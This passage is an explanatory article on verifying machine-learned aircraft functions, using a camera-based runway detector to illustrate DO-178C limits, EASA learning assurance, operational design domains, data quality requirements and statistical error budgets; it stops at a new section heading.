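# Verifying a machine-learned aircraft function from its training and test data

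## Why a learned function cannot be checked line by line

A learned function is an aircraft function whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to examples instead of from rules that people wrote. Finding a runway in a camera image is a typical example, because it is very hard to write down what a runway looks like in every light and weather but fairly easy to collect pictures of runways. Before an aircraft may carry such a function, its maker has to convince an aviation authority that the function does what it should. For ordinary software, that argument depends on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. A learned function can be traced this way only in part, so the maker has to rely instead on evidence about the data, the training and the tests.

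Authorities are currently willing to consider only functions that learn on the ground. The developer trains the model, freezes it and installs it, and it does not change in flight.

### How developers verify conventional airborne software

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C, and authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept it. Under DO-178C, system engineers give the software team the requirements that software must meet. The team refines these into high-level requirements, then into an architecture and low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code with no further information. Trace records link each stage to the next, so every requirement can be followed to the code that implements it, and every piece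 of code back to a requirement that calls for it.

For a landing-gear warning, the high-level requirement is that the software shall warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. The low-level requirement specifies the two signals and the threshold, and the code is a single "if" statement. A reviewer can judge whether the code matches the low-level requirement and whether that requirement matches the high-level one.

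The tests also come from the requirements, because tests written from the code would not check whether the code meets them. A tester would try 499 feet with the gear up (warning), 501 feet with the gear up (no warning) and 499 feet with the gear down (no warning), then add abnormal inputs such as a failed altitude sensor.

Structural coverage comes next. While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute. The main use of this record is to find code that the tests never reached, not to score how well the team tested the software. Code may go unreached because a test or a requirement is missing, because the code is deliberately inactive in this configuration, or because nobody needs it and it must be removed. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that silences the gear warning when a maintenance flag is on. Every requirements-based test passes, because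 no requirement mentions the flag. The coverage report still shows that the branch never ran, and someone has to account for it.

The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more coverage is required. At the lowest level where coverage applies, the tests must execute every statement. At the next, they must make every decision come out both true and false. At the strictest level, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. This takes at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. The three tests above are enough for the gear warning, which has two conditions.

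### A runway detector

One example is a detector that helps guide a landing using images from a forward-facing camera. For each image, it outputs the coordinates of the four runway corners (eight numbers) and a signal for whether a runway is in view. Conventional software then uses the corners to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the approach path. The example is realistic, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the concrete uses of computer vision in aviation.

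The training data are images from many approaches, each labelled with the true positions of the runway corners. If the detector misses a runway, the crew loses the guidance and has to land by other means or go around. If it reports the corners in the wrong place, such as on a parallel taxiway, the guidance appears normal but leads the aircraft to the wrong spot, and in poor visibility the crew may notice late.

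Fitting a model to labelled examples is called supervised learning. Write the model as f, with adjustable numbers w called weights, of which an image model may have millions. For image xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the label, for instance the mean squared distance between output corners and labelled corners. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over n images small:

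L(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

The training program computes how L changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. A low loss on those images does not guarantee a low loss on others, because a model with that many weights can fit details peculiar to its examples. Developers therefore keep three separate data sets. They fit the model to the training set, choose between versions of it on the validation set, and evaluate the final version on the test set.

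### Where the chain breaks

Both ends of the DO-178C chain still apply to a learned detector. At the top, engineers can write what the detector has to achieve, such as a maximum corner error at a given distance. At the bottom, the program that runs the model on the aircraft is ordinary code. A typical neural network layer computes max(0, Wa + b), which means it multiplies its input a by a table of weights W, adds a set of constants b, and replaces negative results with zero. A programmer can write a low-level requirement for that arithmetic, trace the code to it and test it.

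None of this is specific to runways, and the same code would pass the same tests with weights trained to find swimming pools. Everything particular to runways is in the weights, and no written requirement implies that a certain weight should be 0.0173. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, treats this as the central gap, because the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, adds that people cannot interpret the weights, so the side-by-side review is also impossible.

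Structural coverage is little help because it is trivially easy to achieve. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The program carries out the same multiplications for every image, and one image exercises both outcomes of its only real branch, the replacement of negative values with zero, thousands of times. Coverage can expose unintended behaviour in conventional software because that behaviour usually has its own code, which the tests don't run. If a neural network has learned to treat certain taxiway markings as a runway threshold, there is no unexecuted line to find, because the error uses the same weights as the correct behaviour. Researchers have proposed separate coverage measures for neural networks.

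Requirements-based testing is still possible, but each test proves less. The gear warning's requirement divides all inputs into a few groups, and the code handles every input in a group the same way, so one test can represent the whole group. A greyscale image of a million pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^1,000,000 possible values, and nobody has a written rule for dividing these into groups that the network handles the same way. A correct answer on one image therefore does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. The remaining options are statistical arguments over many images or mathematical proof about the model.

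Each labelled image is in a sense a requirement, because it specifies the right output for that image alone. Any errors or omissions in the labelled images carry over into the function without being written down as a statement that a reviewer could object to. This is why so much of the verification effort moves to the data.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing software, hardware and system standards fit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees, because the behaviour of a learned model cannot be separated from the data and the process that produced it (EASA, 2026). To fill the gap, EASA proposes "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found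 and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

### Failure classes and development assurance levels

How much evidence an authority requires depends on the consequences of a failure. Safety engineers sort a system's possible failures into classes, each with a target probability and a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously the developer must work. The figures below are typical for large aeroplanes; some categories of small aeroplane have looser targets.

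| Failure class | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload; possible injuries | below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | below 10⁻³ (for reference; no calculation needed) | D |
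| No safety effect | None | none | E |

The failure probabilities were made for parts that wear out or break at random, and software does neither. A programming error, if present, takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives. DO-178C therefore sets more objectives at higher software levels rather than converting each level into a failure rate. There are 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A.

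A learned function doesn't fit this division well. Even when its code has no errors, it can give wrong answers on some share of images, so it has an error rate in ordinary operation, which conventional software is not supposed to have. In the same presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also say that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In practice, the maker of the runway detector needs both a DAL for the development work and a figure for how often the corners may be wrong.

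The class depends on how the aircraft uses the detector. If an automatic landing in fog relied on it alone, misplaced corners could be catastrophic, which means DAL A. If it only supports a pilot who can see the runway and has other guidance, the effect may be major or minor, which means DAL C or D. EASA will initially accept no item at DAL A or B inside a supervised-learning component, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives have no settled method yet. The developer also may not lower the level of an item inside such a component, as engineers sometimes can in conventional systems where independent items back one another up. For now, developers therefore have to design the aircraft around the detector so that the effect of a wrong answer is major at worst.

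At DAL D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor a trace from source code to low-level requirements. Most of the verification evidence that a learned function cannot provide is therefore required only from DAL C upward.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and verification going up the right. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, adds a second V to make a W. The left V covers data and learning and ends with a verified trained model, and the right V covers putting that model on the aircraft computer.

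The unit that goes through the process is the ML constituent: the model or models plus the data processing they need to run, treated as one thing for assurance. For the runway detector this means the network, the code that crops and scales the camera image, and the code that turns raw outputs into corner positions. The steps are these:

1. Planning: the developer proposes how it will meet each objective.
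2. Requirements and architecture: it writes down what the constituent must do, in which conditions (the operational design domain), and what quality the data must have.
3. Data management: it collects, labels and prepares the data, splits them into the three sets and verifies them.
4. Learning process management: it chooses the type of model, the training method and the measures of performance.
5. Model training: it fits the model and selects a version.
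6. Learning process verification: it judges the trained model on the test set.
7. Model implementation: it converts the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft computer.
8. Inference model verification and integration: it checks that the converted model still behaves as the trained one did, on the target hardware.
9. Independent data and learning verification: it checks, with independence from the people who did the work, that the data and learning steps were sound.
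10. Requirements verification: it tests the whole constituent against the requirements from step 2.

Developers go through this process more than once, because data work and training turn up requirements that nobody had at the start. EASA wants those requirements sent back to the system engineers and the safety assessment (objectives DA-08 and DA-09). For example, if the team cannot get usable images of snow-covered runways during data collection, it may decide to exclude snow. The safety engineers have to know about that decision because it changes where the aircraft may use the function.

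Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the learning steps in the planned industry standard, the W, as a layer between system development, which still follows ARP4754B, and software and hardware development, which still follow DO-178C and DO-254 respectively. The check that the implemented model is still faithful to the trained one does not fit into software and hardware development, because it has to be done after the items are integrated, not on each item separately.

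### Where the rules stand

Europe has no binding rules yet for learned functions on aircraft. Issue 02 is guidance issued ahead of such rules, and EASA can apply it to a particular project through documents such as a certification review item, which records how an applicant will deal with a novel feature. The guidance covers supervised learning and, with tighter limits, unsupervised learning. It applies only to frozen models in systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight.

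On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. This proposal is generic. EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules of each aviation domain, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

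The other text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for consultation until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes its additions as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. The changes seem smaller for a frozen runway detector. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, reports that learning assurance and the W remain, and that EASA now calls the declared operating conditions a "proxy" for the missing traceability. The essay also describes a proposal that is less strict than Issue 02. If a function demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could be lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If this remains after consultation, it could matter to landing aids, because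 their makers tend to argue that they prevent accidents.

The industry standard is running late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering body behind ARP4754B, has worked since 2019 on the standard, which will appear as both ED-324 and ARP6983. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two organizations were aiming to publish in June 2026. The standard would cover supervised, non-adaptive learning up to DAL C and leave out security and human factors. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues name timing as EASA's main worry about the standard, because EASA wanted the text in time to support its rulemaking.

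The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes applications first and intends to generalise from them, whereas EASA writes the framework before taking applications. The FAA settles novel questions case by case in issue papers, which record the means of compliance agreed with an applicant. Like EASA, it begins with models that no longer learn in service and with functions of low criticality.

The sharper disagreement is over what counts as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA would have applicants write requirements for measurable properties of the model, then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties are the model's precision against the modelling data, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical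 confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of the data. The concern has some merit, since a developer can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor detector. But measurements of several of these properties are only as good as the data behind them. Precision measured against wrong labels is worthless, so evidence about the finished model also depends on evidence about the process, including how the labels were produced.

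The FAA's approach has produced one worked precedent. Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the paper's three authors, built an advisory function that recommends cruise altitudes to the pilot, and agreed a means of compliance with the FAA in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as a sign that existing processes can certify a neural network. The example is encouraging, but it is an easy case because the function is DAL D and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing resources. That algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input the developer wants to test. A runway detector has no such algorithm, so its developer has to make the case from the labels.

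## Stating what the function must do

Although a runway's appearance is hard to describe, a developer can write down how accurate the reported corners must be, what the detector should output when no runway is in view, what conditions it must work in, and how good its images and labels must be. All later evidence depends on these statements, so a gap in them is hard to make up for afterwards.

### Requirements on the detector

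Objective DA-02 in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper lists the minimum: safety, information security, functional, operational and interface requirements, plus any others such as scalability. A functional requirement for the runway detector might be that each reported corner lies within two pixels of its true position. An interface requirement would fix the order and format of the eight numbers and the signal for "no runway in view". The operational requirements, which are less familiar from ordinary software, include monitoring whether the detector is within its intended conditions, recognising images unlike those it should handle, and recording data for later investigation.

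The developer needs to state the accuracy requirements in both pixels and metres, with a calculation that connects them. Pixels are convenient for comparing outputs with labels, but the safety engineers need to know how far the aircraft could stray from the approach path. The conversion depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the camera image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At a distance of 3,000 m, an error of one pixel to the side puts a runway corner about 3.5 m out. On a 3-degree approach, an error of one pixel up or down puts the corner about 66 m out along the ground, because the camera looks at the runway from a very shallow angle.

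Engineers can check such requirements before anyone collects an image. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, lists five properties that formally written requirements should have. They should be complete, correct, consistent, realizable and verifiable. The least obvious is "realizable", which means that for every input the environment can produce, some output satisfies all the requirements at once. Suppose the detector must report the corners whenever a runway is in view, but must report no corners when the image is badly blurred. These requirements are consistent, because the detector can satisfy both on a sharp image, but they permit no output for a badly blurred image of a runway. Formal tools can find many such conflicts. Developers who miss this one will have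 to label blurred images without knowing which answer is right.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) states the ranges and combinations of conditions in which the ML constituent has to work. It refines a coarser description of the conditions for the whole system, which EASA calls the operational domain. One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean, for light aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day, in weather good enough for visual flight. A pilot can use that description to decide when to use the system, but a data team needs more detail to decide which images to collect. Under Objective DA-03, the developer should therefore define parameters for the ML constituent and trace them to the system-level ones where these exist. Some parameters, such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera, have no system-level counterpart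 because they belong to the sensor.

A small ODD for the runway detector could look like this, with illustrative values:

| Parameter | Range | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway threshold | 300 to 5,000 m | at most 140 times the runway's width, and at most 60% of the visibility |
| Height above threshold | 13 to 350 m | approach angle of 2.5° to 4°, so 13 to 21 m at the near end and 218 to 350 m at the far end |
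| Runway width | 18 to 60 m | none |
| Runway surface | asphalt or concrete, dry or wet | none |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | none |
| Sun elevation | 5° or more | 15° or more if the sun is within 20° of the camera's direction |
| Image blur | up to 2 pixels | none |
| Surroundings | open country, built-up area, forest or coast | none |

Without the dependencies, the ranges would include many combinations that cannot occur, such as a height of 350 m at a distance of 300 m. EASA wants developers to identify these combinations. Other dependencies reflect what the camera can resolve. A runway 18 m wide is only about three pixels across at 5,000 m. Limiting the distance to 140 times the width keeps every runway at least six pixels across, so the detector has to find the narrowest runways only within about 2,500 m.

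An ODD range may be narrower than the range for the whole system. If crews may fly with the sun at 3° but the ODD stops at 5°, the system has to detect when the sun is below 5° and withdraw the guidance, which is one reason DA-02 calls for monitoring. The sun's elevation is easy to monitor because a computer can calculate it from the time and position, but a light aircraft has no instrument for visibility, so that limit may depend on the pilot's judgement. In exceptional cases, the ODD range may be wider than the system's. For example, training on approach angles from 2° to 5° could make the detector more accurate between 2.5° and 4°.

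Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. Werner proposes deriving the ODD step by step from the concept of operations, the operational domain and a breakdown of the system's functions. Whatever the method, objective DA-07 calls for validation, and EASA expects experts in both the aircraft system and the ML constituent to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

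*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also uses the ODD to classify data, in categories that the NASA report adopts. Edge and corner cases lie at the limits of the parameters or of their valid combinations, such as an 18 m runway seen at the greatest permitted distance with the sun at 5°. All other data inside the ODD are nominal, and data outside it are outliers. A novelty is an input that the ODD wrongly includes or excludes, which indicates a fault in the ODD itself. A singularity is an input inside the ODD where the output need not be stable. For instance, when the runway is just entering the picture, a tiny movement should change the signal from "not in view" to "in view".

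### Conditions that resist parameters

Sun elevation is a number, so a developer can state its range, sample the range evenly and test both ends. The surroundings in the last row of the table, such as open country and coast, cannot be placed on a scale, so a developer cannot identify the extreme ones. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", which defines them by meaning, through categories such as types of weather or times of year.

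Categories are a weak substitute for ranges. Two built-up areas can look less alike than a built-up area and a stretch of coast. A list of categories also covers only the differences that somebody thought of. Suppose a company builds a solar farm next to a runway, and the panels form long dark rectangles parallel to it. The approach to that runway still satisfies every row of the table and still counts as "open country", but the training images may contain nothing like it.

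The developer could avoid much of the problem by listing runways instead of describing them. If the ODD were 40 named runways, the developer could photograph each one in every season. The product would be much less useful, though, and the list would need updating as buildings go up and markings change. For a detector meant to work at any suitable runway, the developer can only sample the scenery and argue that the sample is varied enough, because methods for checking completeness need parameters.

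### Data quality requirements

Objective DA-04 asks for written requirements on the data used for training, testing and verification. EASA takes ED-76A, an existing standard for processing aeronautical data, as the starting point and adds what learning requires. For the runway detector, the requirements might include these:

| Subject | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image comes from a forward-facing camera on approach to a hard-surface runway. |
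| Origin and traceability | Each image has a record of its flight, camera and time, and of every later processing step. |
| Annotation | Two people mark the corners separately, and a third settles differences of more than one pixel. |
| Accuracy and format | Labelled corners lie within half a pixel of the true position, in 1,000 × 1,000 greyscale images. |
| Integrity | A checksum taken at collection matches one taken just before training. |
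| Timeliness | The runway's markings have not changed since the date of the image. |
| Completeness and representativeness | The images fill every feasible combination of distance, width and sun elevation, and hazy approaches are as common as in expected operation. |
| Independence | No approach contributes images to both the training set and the test set. |

Several of these requirements follow from those on the detector. The labels must be more accurate than the detector, because labels that may be off by two pixels cannot show that its outputs are accurate to two pixels. The completeness requirement makes sense only once the ODD defines which combinations are feasible.

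EASA expects these requirements to be stricter at higher assurance levels. For a function of low criticality, it would consider letting the test set share some data with the other sets. That seems unwise for a runway detector, because consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical, and even a small overlap could inflate the test score. EASA also lets the developer treat a later stage, such as delivery, as the origin of data from an outside supplier, if the developer explains how the supplier managed the data up to that point.

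### Whether the data set is a specification

All of these are requirements about the data. Agogino and colleagues take a stronger view, writing that data can themselves be seen as "instances of the requirements" on the trained model's behaviour.

There is a good case for treating labelled images as requirements. Only the labelled image specifies the intended output for that image precisely enough to test. This view also gives reviewers a familiar standard. Validating conventional requirements means determining that they are correct and complete, and Agogino and colleagues set a similar standard for data. They call data valid when they are representative and relevant, and therefore also accurate and complete. The view also affects change control, because adding 500 pictures of wet runways would change the specification, and the safety engineers should be told.

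The main objection is that the examples don't define the output for any other image, and nearly all the images in flight will be new. A program that stored each training image with its label and answered "no runway" to anything else would satisfy the data set perfectly but be useless. To rule it out, someone must add the requirement that the function also work on new images from the ODD, which is not contained in any labelled image. Developers also routinely accept a model that gets some of its training examples wrong, whereas nobody would accept conventional software that failed a few of its low-level requirements.

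The examples can also be wrong. On some runways the threshold, where the part available for landing begins, lies well beyond the start of the pavement. If the annotators mark the start of the pavement instead, in both the training and test images, the detector will pass its tests while reporting the wrong corners. Written requirements can contain the same mistake, and tests based on them will also pass, but a reviewer would notice it more easily in one sentence about thresholds than in 100,000 sets of coordinates.

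Developers also sometimes distort the data on purpose. If closed runways are rare, a training set with realistic proportions may teach a classifier to ignore them, so the team adds extra examples. Agogino and colleagues describe such a balanced set as biased but desirable. Used as a specification, it would overstate how often the classifier will encounter closed runways.

On balance the objections seem stronger. A data set is better understood as a large collection of examples of a requirement that is only partly written down. The written part consists of the ODD, the accuracy limits and the instructions to annotators. An instruction such as "mark the landing threshold, not the edge of the pavement" is about as close to a low-level requirement as a learned function allows. EASA's guidance fits this reading, since it places requirements on data without treating each image as a requirement.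 But in a conference paper of September 2026, EASA concedes that the behaviour of such systems "may be difficult to describe fully" by passing requirements down from level to level. Those who treat the data as requirements are still right about change control, because new training data can change what the function does.

Agogino and colleagues suggest a partial link between the written requirements and the data. An engineer writes a requirement in formal logic, and a method derives from it the cases in which each condition separately affects the outcome. The data set should contain at least one example of each case. If the detector must signal "no runway" when the runway is closed or out of view, the data need one image with a closed runway in view and another taken when the runway is open but out of view. The method works only for conditions that an engineer can express in logic, so it helps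 little with scenery.

### The evidence in NASA's account

The NASA report sets out more broadly what evidence an authority should expect for a machine-learned component. It defines evidence as a product of the development, such as a document or a test result, together with a statement about it that someone can verify. An ODD table alone is only a product. It becomes evidence with a statement such as "every parameter traces to a system requirement or to the camera", which a reviewer can confirm or refute. The minimum covers these subjects:

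- the system and its operating context, including a valid and complete ODD
- the requirements on the component and its models
- the data
- performance, measured during training, on the finished model and again on the version converted for the aircraft
- the architecture of the component and of the model
- the results of verifying and validating all of these

Two simple checks are that every requirement on the component refers to at least one ODD parameter and that every parameter appears in at least one requirement. If the runway's surface is a parameter but no requirement refers to it, either a requirement is missing or the parameter is unnecessary.

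The report leaves open how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality. It also warns that measures of model performance "do not readily relate to safety objectives". A safety assessment produces a figure such as 10⁻³ failures per flight hour, while a machine-learning team measures the share of images its model gets wrong.

### From a safety target to a model metric

Existing guidance does not explain how to get from the safety figure to the model's error rate. Pai (2025), one of the report's contributors, has since worked out a way in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, using the example of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs, and conventional code alerts the crew once it confirms a sign. Pai analyses only the alert, not the automatic braking.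 Because the pilots should see the signs for themselves, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system set a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. Halving that, on the assumption that an aircraft meets two signs per flight, gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

A frozen network doesn't fail at random as hardware can, since it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai's justification for giving it a failure probability is that the images themselves arrive with some frequency, so wrong answers have a frequency too:

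P(failure) = Σₓ wrong(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting image x, and wrong(x) is 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if not. The result depends on the surroundings as much as on the network. Suppose the runway detector misses the runway in 30% of frames with a low sun and in 0.4% of all others. If 2% of frames have a low sun, the overall miss rate is about 1%. At an airfield where 10% of frames have a low sun, the same detector misses the runway in 3.4% of frames. A developer therefore has to state both the ranges of the conditions in the ODD and how often those conditions occur.

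The next step is from signs to images. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 m during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, then needs another 20 m to stop. If the network can first detect a sign from 85 m away, about 19 m remain, or 1.2 seconds. Pai works with 12 images for this window. The code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system fails when the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with the same probability p, and the misses are independent, then

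P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten would thus be good enough, because the code combines 12 answers.

Pai then estimates how many images are needed to show this. The requirements are an expected error of at most 0.124 on new images and a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test set. Pai takes half of the difference as the tolerance, ε = 0.012, and accepts a probability of δ = 0.001 that the measured rate is further than this from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average, then gives the number of independent images:

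n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) ≈ 26,393

The figure is pessimistic because the inequality assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. Halving the tolerance would quadruple it.

The weak point is the assumption that errors on different images are independent. Successive images show the same sign from nearly the same place, and Pai acknowledges that their errors are not independent. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which the developer must then verify on realistic sequences. That is reasonable, but it does not justify Pai's claim that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction". For example, a network could work perfectly in nine encounters out of ten and miss all 12 images in the tenth because the sun is behind the sign. Its miss rate per image would be 0.1, as required, yet the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.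 Only a test of whole encounters would reveal this, and 26,393 images make up only about 2,200 encounters if they come in sets of 12. Pai also leaves out false alarms and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

### When misses come in runs

The runway detector has the same problem. Suppose it misses a frame with probability 0.01, and the guidance fails after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing five given consecutive frames is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.0066, which is 66 million times as high. A test that reports only the miss rate would give the same result, 1%, in both cases.

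At ten frames per second, a one-minute approach has 600 frames. Over an approach of that length, the guidance would fail about 6 times in 100 million if misses were independent, but about one time in three with the runs of misses.

This can happen even when one miss doesn't cause another, because shared conditions are enough. For example, the detector that misses 30% of frames when the sun is low encounters a low sun on 2% of approaches. Even if its misses are independent under the same lighting, the probability of five in a row is about 0.02 × 0.3⁵, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly half a million times the figure for fully independent misses.

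The developer therefore needs a requirement on runs of misses as well as on single frames. One candidate metric is the probability c that another miss follows a miss. If c stays constant along a run, the probability of missing five given consecutive frames is 0.01 · c⁴, where 0.01 is the probability of missing a single frame. Keeping this below 10⁻⁵ requires c to be at most about 0.18. Measuring c requires unbroken video of many approaches, with the frames in their original order. The data quality requirements must specify this from the start, because c cannot be measured from a collection of separate images, however large and well labelled it is.

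## Checking that the data cover the operating conditions

The data quality requirements for the runway detector call for images that are complete and representative. A data set is complete if it contains enough examples from every part of the ODD. It is representative if each condition is about as common in the data as it will be in operation. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, calls for both properties in the training, validation and test sets, because without them test results are a poor guide to performance on new images. The two properties conflict, though, because a representative sample of landings contains few rare conditions, and adding more of them makes the sample less representative.

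### A test set with too much fog

The ODD in the previous section excludes fog, so take a version of the detector that has to work in fog as well. Let each test case be one landing, scored at a fixed distance from the runway, and suppose that 1% of landings take place in fog. A random test set of 10,000 landings would then include about 100 foggy ones. If the detector gets 5% of those wrong, the developer would expect to see five errors but could easily see two or eight, which is too imprecise to be much use. The developer therefore adds foggy landings and removes clear ones until fog makes up 30% of the set:

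| Condition | Share of landings in operation | Share of test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Fog | 1% | 30% | 5% |

The raw error on this test set is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5% = 1.57%. The error in operation is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%, less than a tenth of the raw figure. A test set with no fog would understate the error in operation, giving 0.1%.

The calculation for operation is an example of reweighting. If eₖ is the error rate in condition k and qₖ is that condition's share of operations, then

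e(operation) = Σₖ qₖ · eₖ

This is the same as giving each foggy landing in the test set a weight of 0.01/0.30, or 1/30, and each clear one a weight of 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. The standard error of the operational figure is about 0.04 percentage points with either test set, but the extra fog reduces the standard error of the fog figure from 2.2 points to 0.4.

The developer should report both the average error rate of 0.149% and the 5% error rate for landings in fog. Only 1% of landings are in fog, but they account for a third of all errors, and the average understates the error rate a crew faces in those conditions.

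Reweighting rests on two assumptions that the test set cannot confirm. The operating shares must be right, and they vary between airfields, as in the earlier low-sun example. The test landings within each condition must also resemble those in operation. Suppose the detector fails on 2% of landings in thin fog and 20% in thick fog. If a sixth of the foggy test landings were in thick fog, the error rate in fog is the 5% in the table. If half the foggy landings in operation are in thick fog, the rate is 11% and the overall error rate is 0.209%. The developer could treat thin and thick fog as separate conditions, but the test landings within each would still have to resemble those in operation. Reweighting also cannot make up for a condition with no test landings.

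*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme from the certification company TÜV Austria. The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the domain in which a system will work, and a test on independent samples from that domain. Inadequate domain definitions are among the common faults the auditors have found. On this view, the shares used for reweighting are part of the domain definition, so an auditor should ask where they came from.

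One sensible way to build the test set is to draw a random sample of landings, then add rare conditions as a marked supplement. The random part stays representative, and the whole set covers more conditions. Because the supplement is marked, the developer knows which weights to apply.

### Counting images in each part of the ODD

Objective DM-07 in Issue 02 requires developers to verify the data throughout data management. EASA suggests methods but does not prescribe any. It also advises developers to decide what a method must achieve before choosing one, since otherwise a team could try several and report the one its data happened to pass.

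The most direct check of completeness is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and count the data points in each. The developer splits every parameter into bands, as finely as the function requires, and each combination of bands forms a cell. The developer then removes combinations that cannot occur, counts the data points in each remaining cell, and investigates every cell with too few. The remedy may be to collect more images, add altered or synthetic ones, or narrow the ODD.

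The number of cells grows very quickly as parameters are added. Suppose the runway detector's ODD has ten bands of distance, five of approach angle, four of runway width, four of visibility, six of sun elevation and three of blur, plus four types of surface and four of surroundings. That makes 230,400 cells before impossible combinations are removed. A thousand approaches with 600 frames each would provide 600,000 images, an average of more than two per cell. But the runway, the weather and the sun hardly change within one approach. If only the distance varies much, each approach reaches about ten cells, so the thousand approaches reach at most 10,000, or about 4%. In practice, developers have to use coarser cells or cover only every pair of bands instead of every full combination.

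Coarse cells can hide gaps because the points inside one may be bunched together. A cell for sun elevations from 5° to 15° looks full even if every image in it has the sun at 14°. Counting also checks only the parameters in the ODD, so it would miss the solar farm beside the runway in the earlier example.

For data with few dimensions, EASA also mentions a graph-based analysis, which arranges the combinations of features in the data as branches of a tree. In the runway data, the first branching might separate wet surfaces from dry ones, and the next might separate runways by width. The developer then looks at which branches account for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. If a few branches contain half of all approaches, the data set is unbalanced. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since a data set meant to represent operations should be unbalanced if operations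 are.

### Comparing distributions

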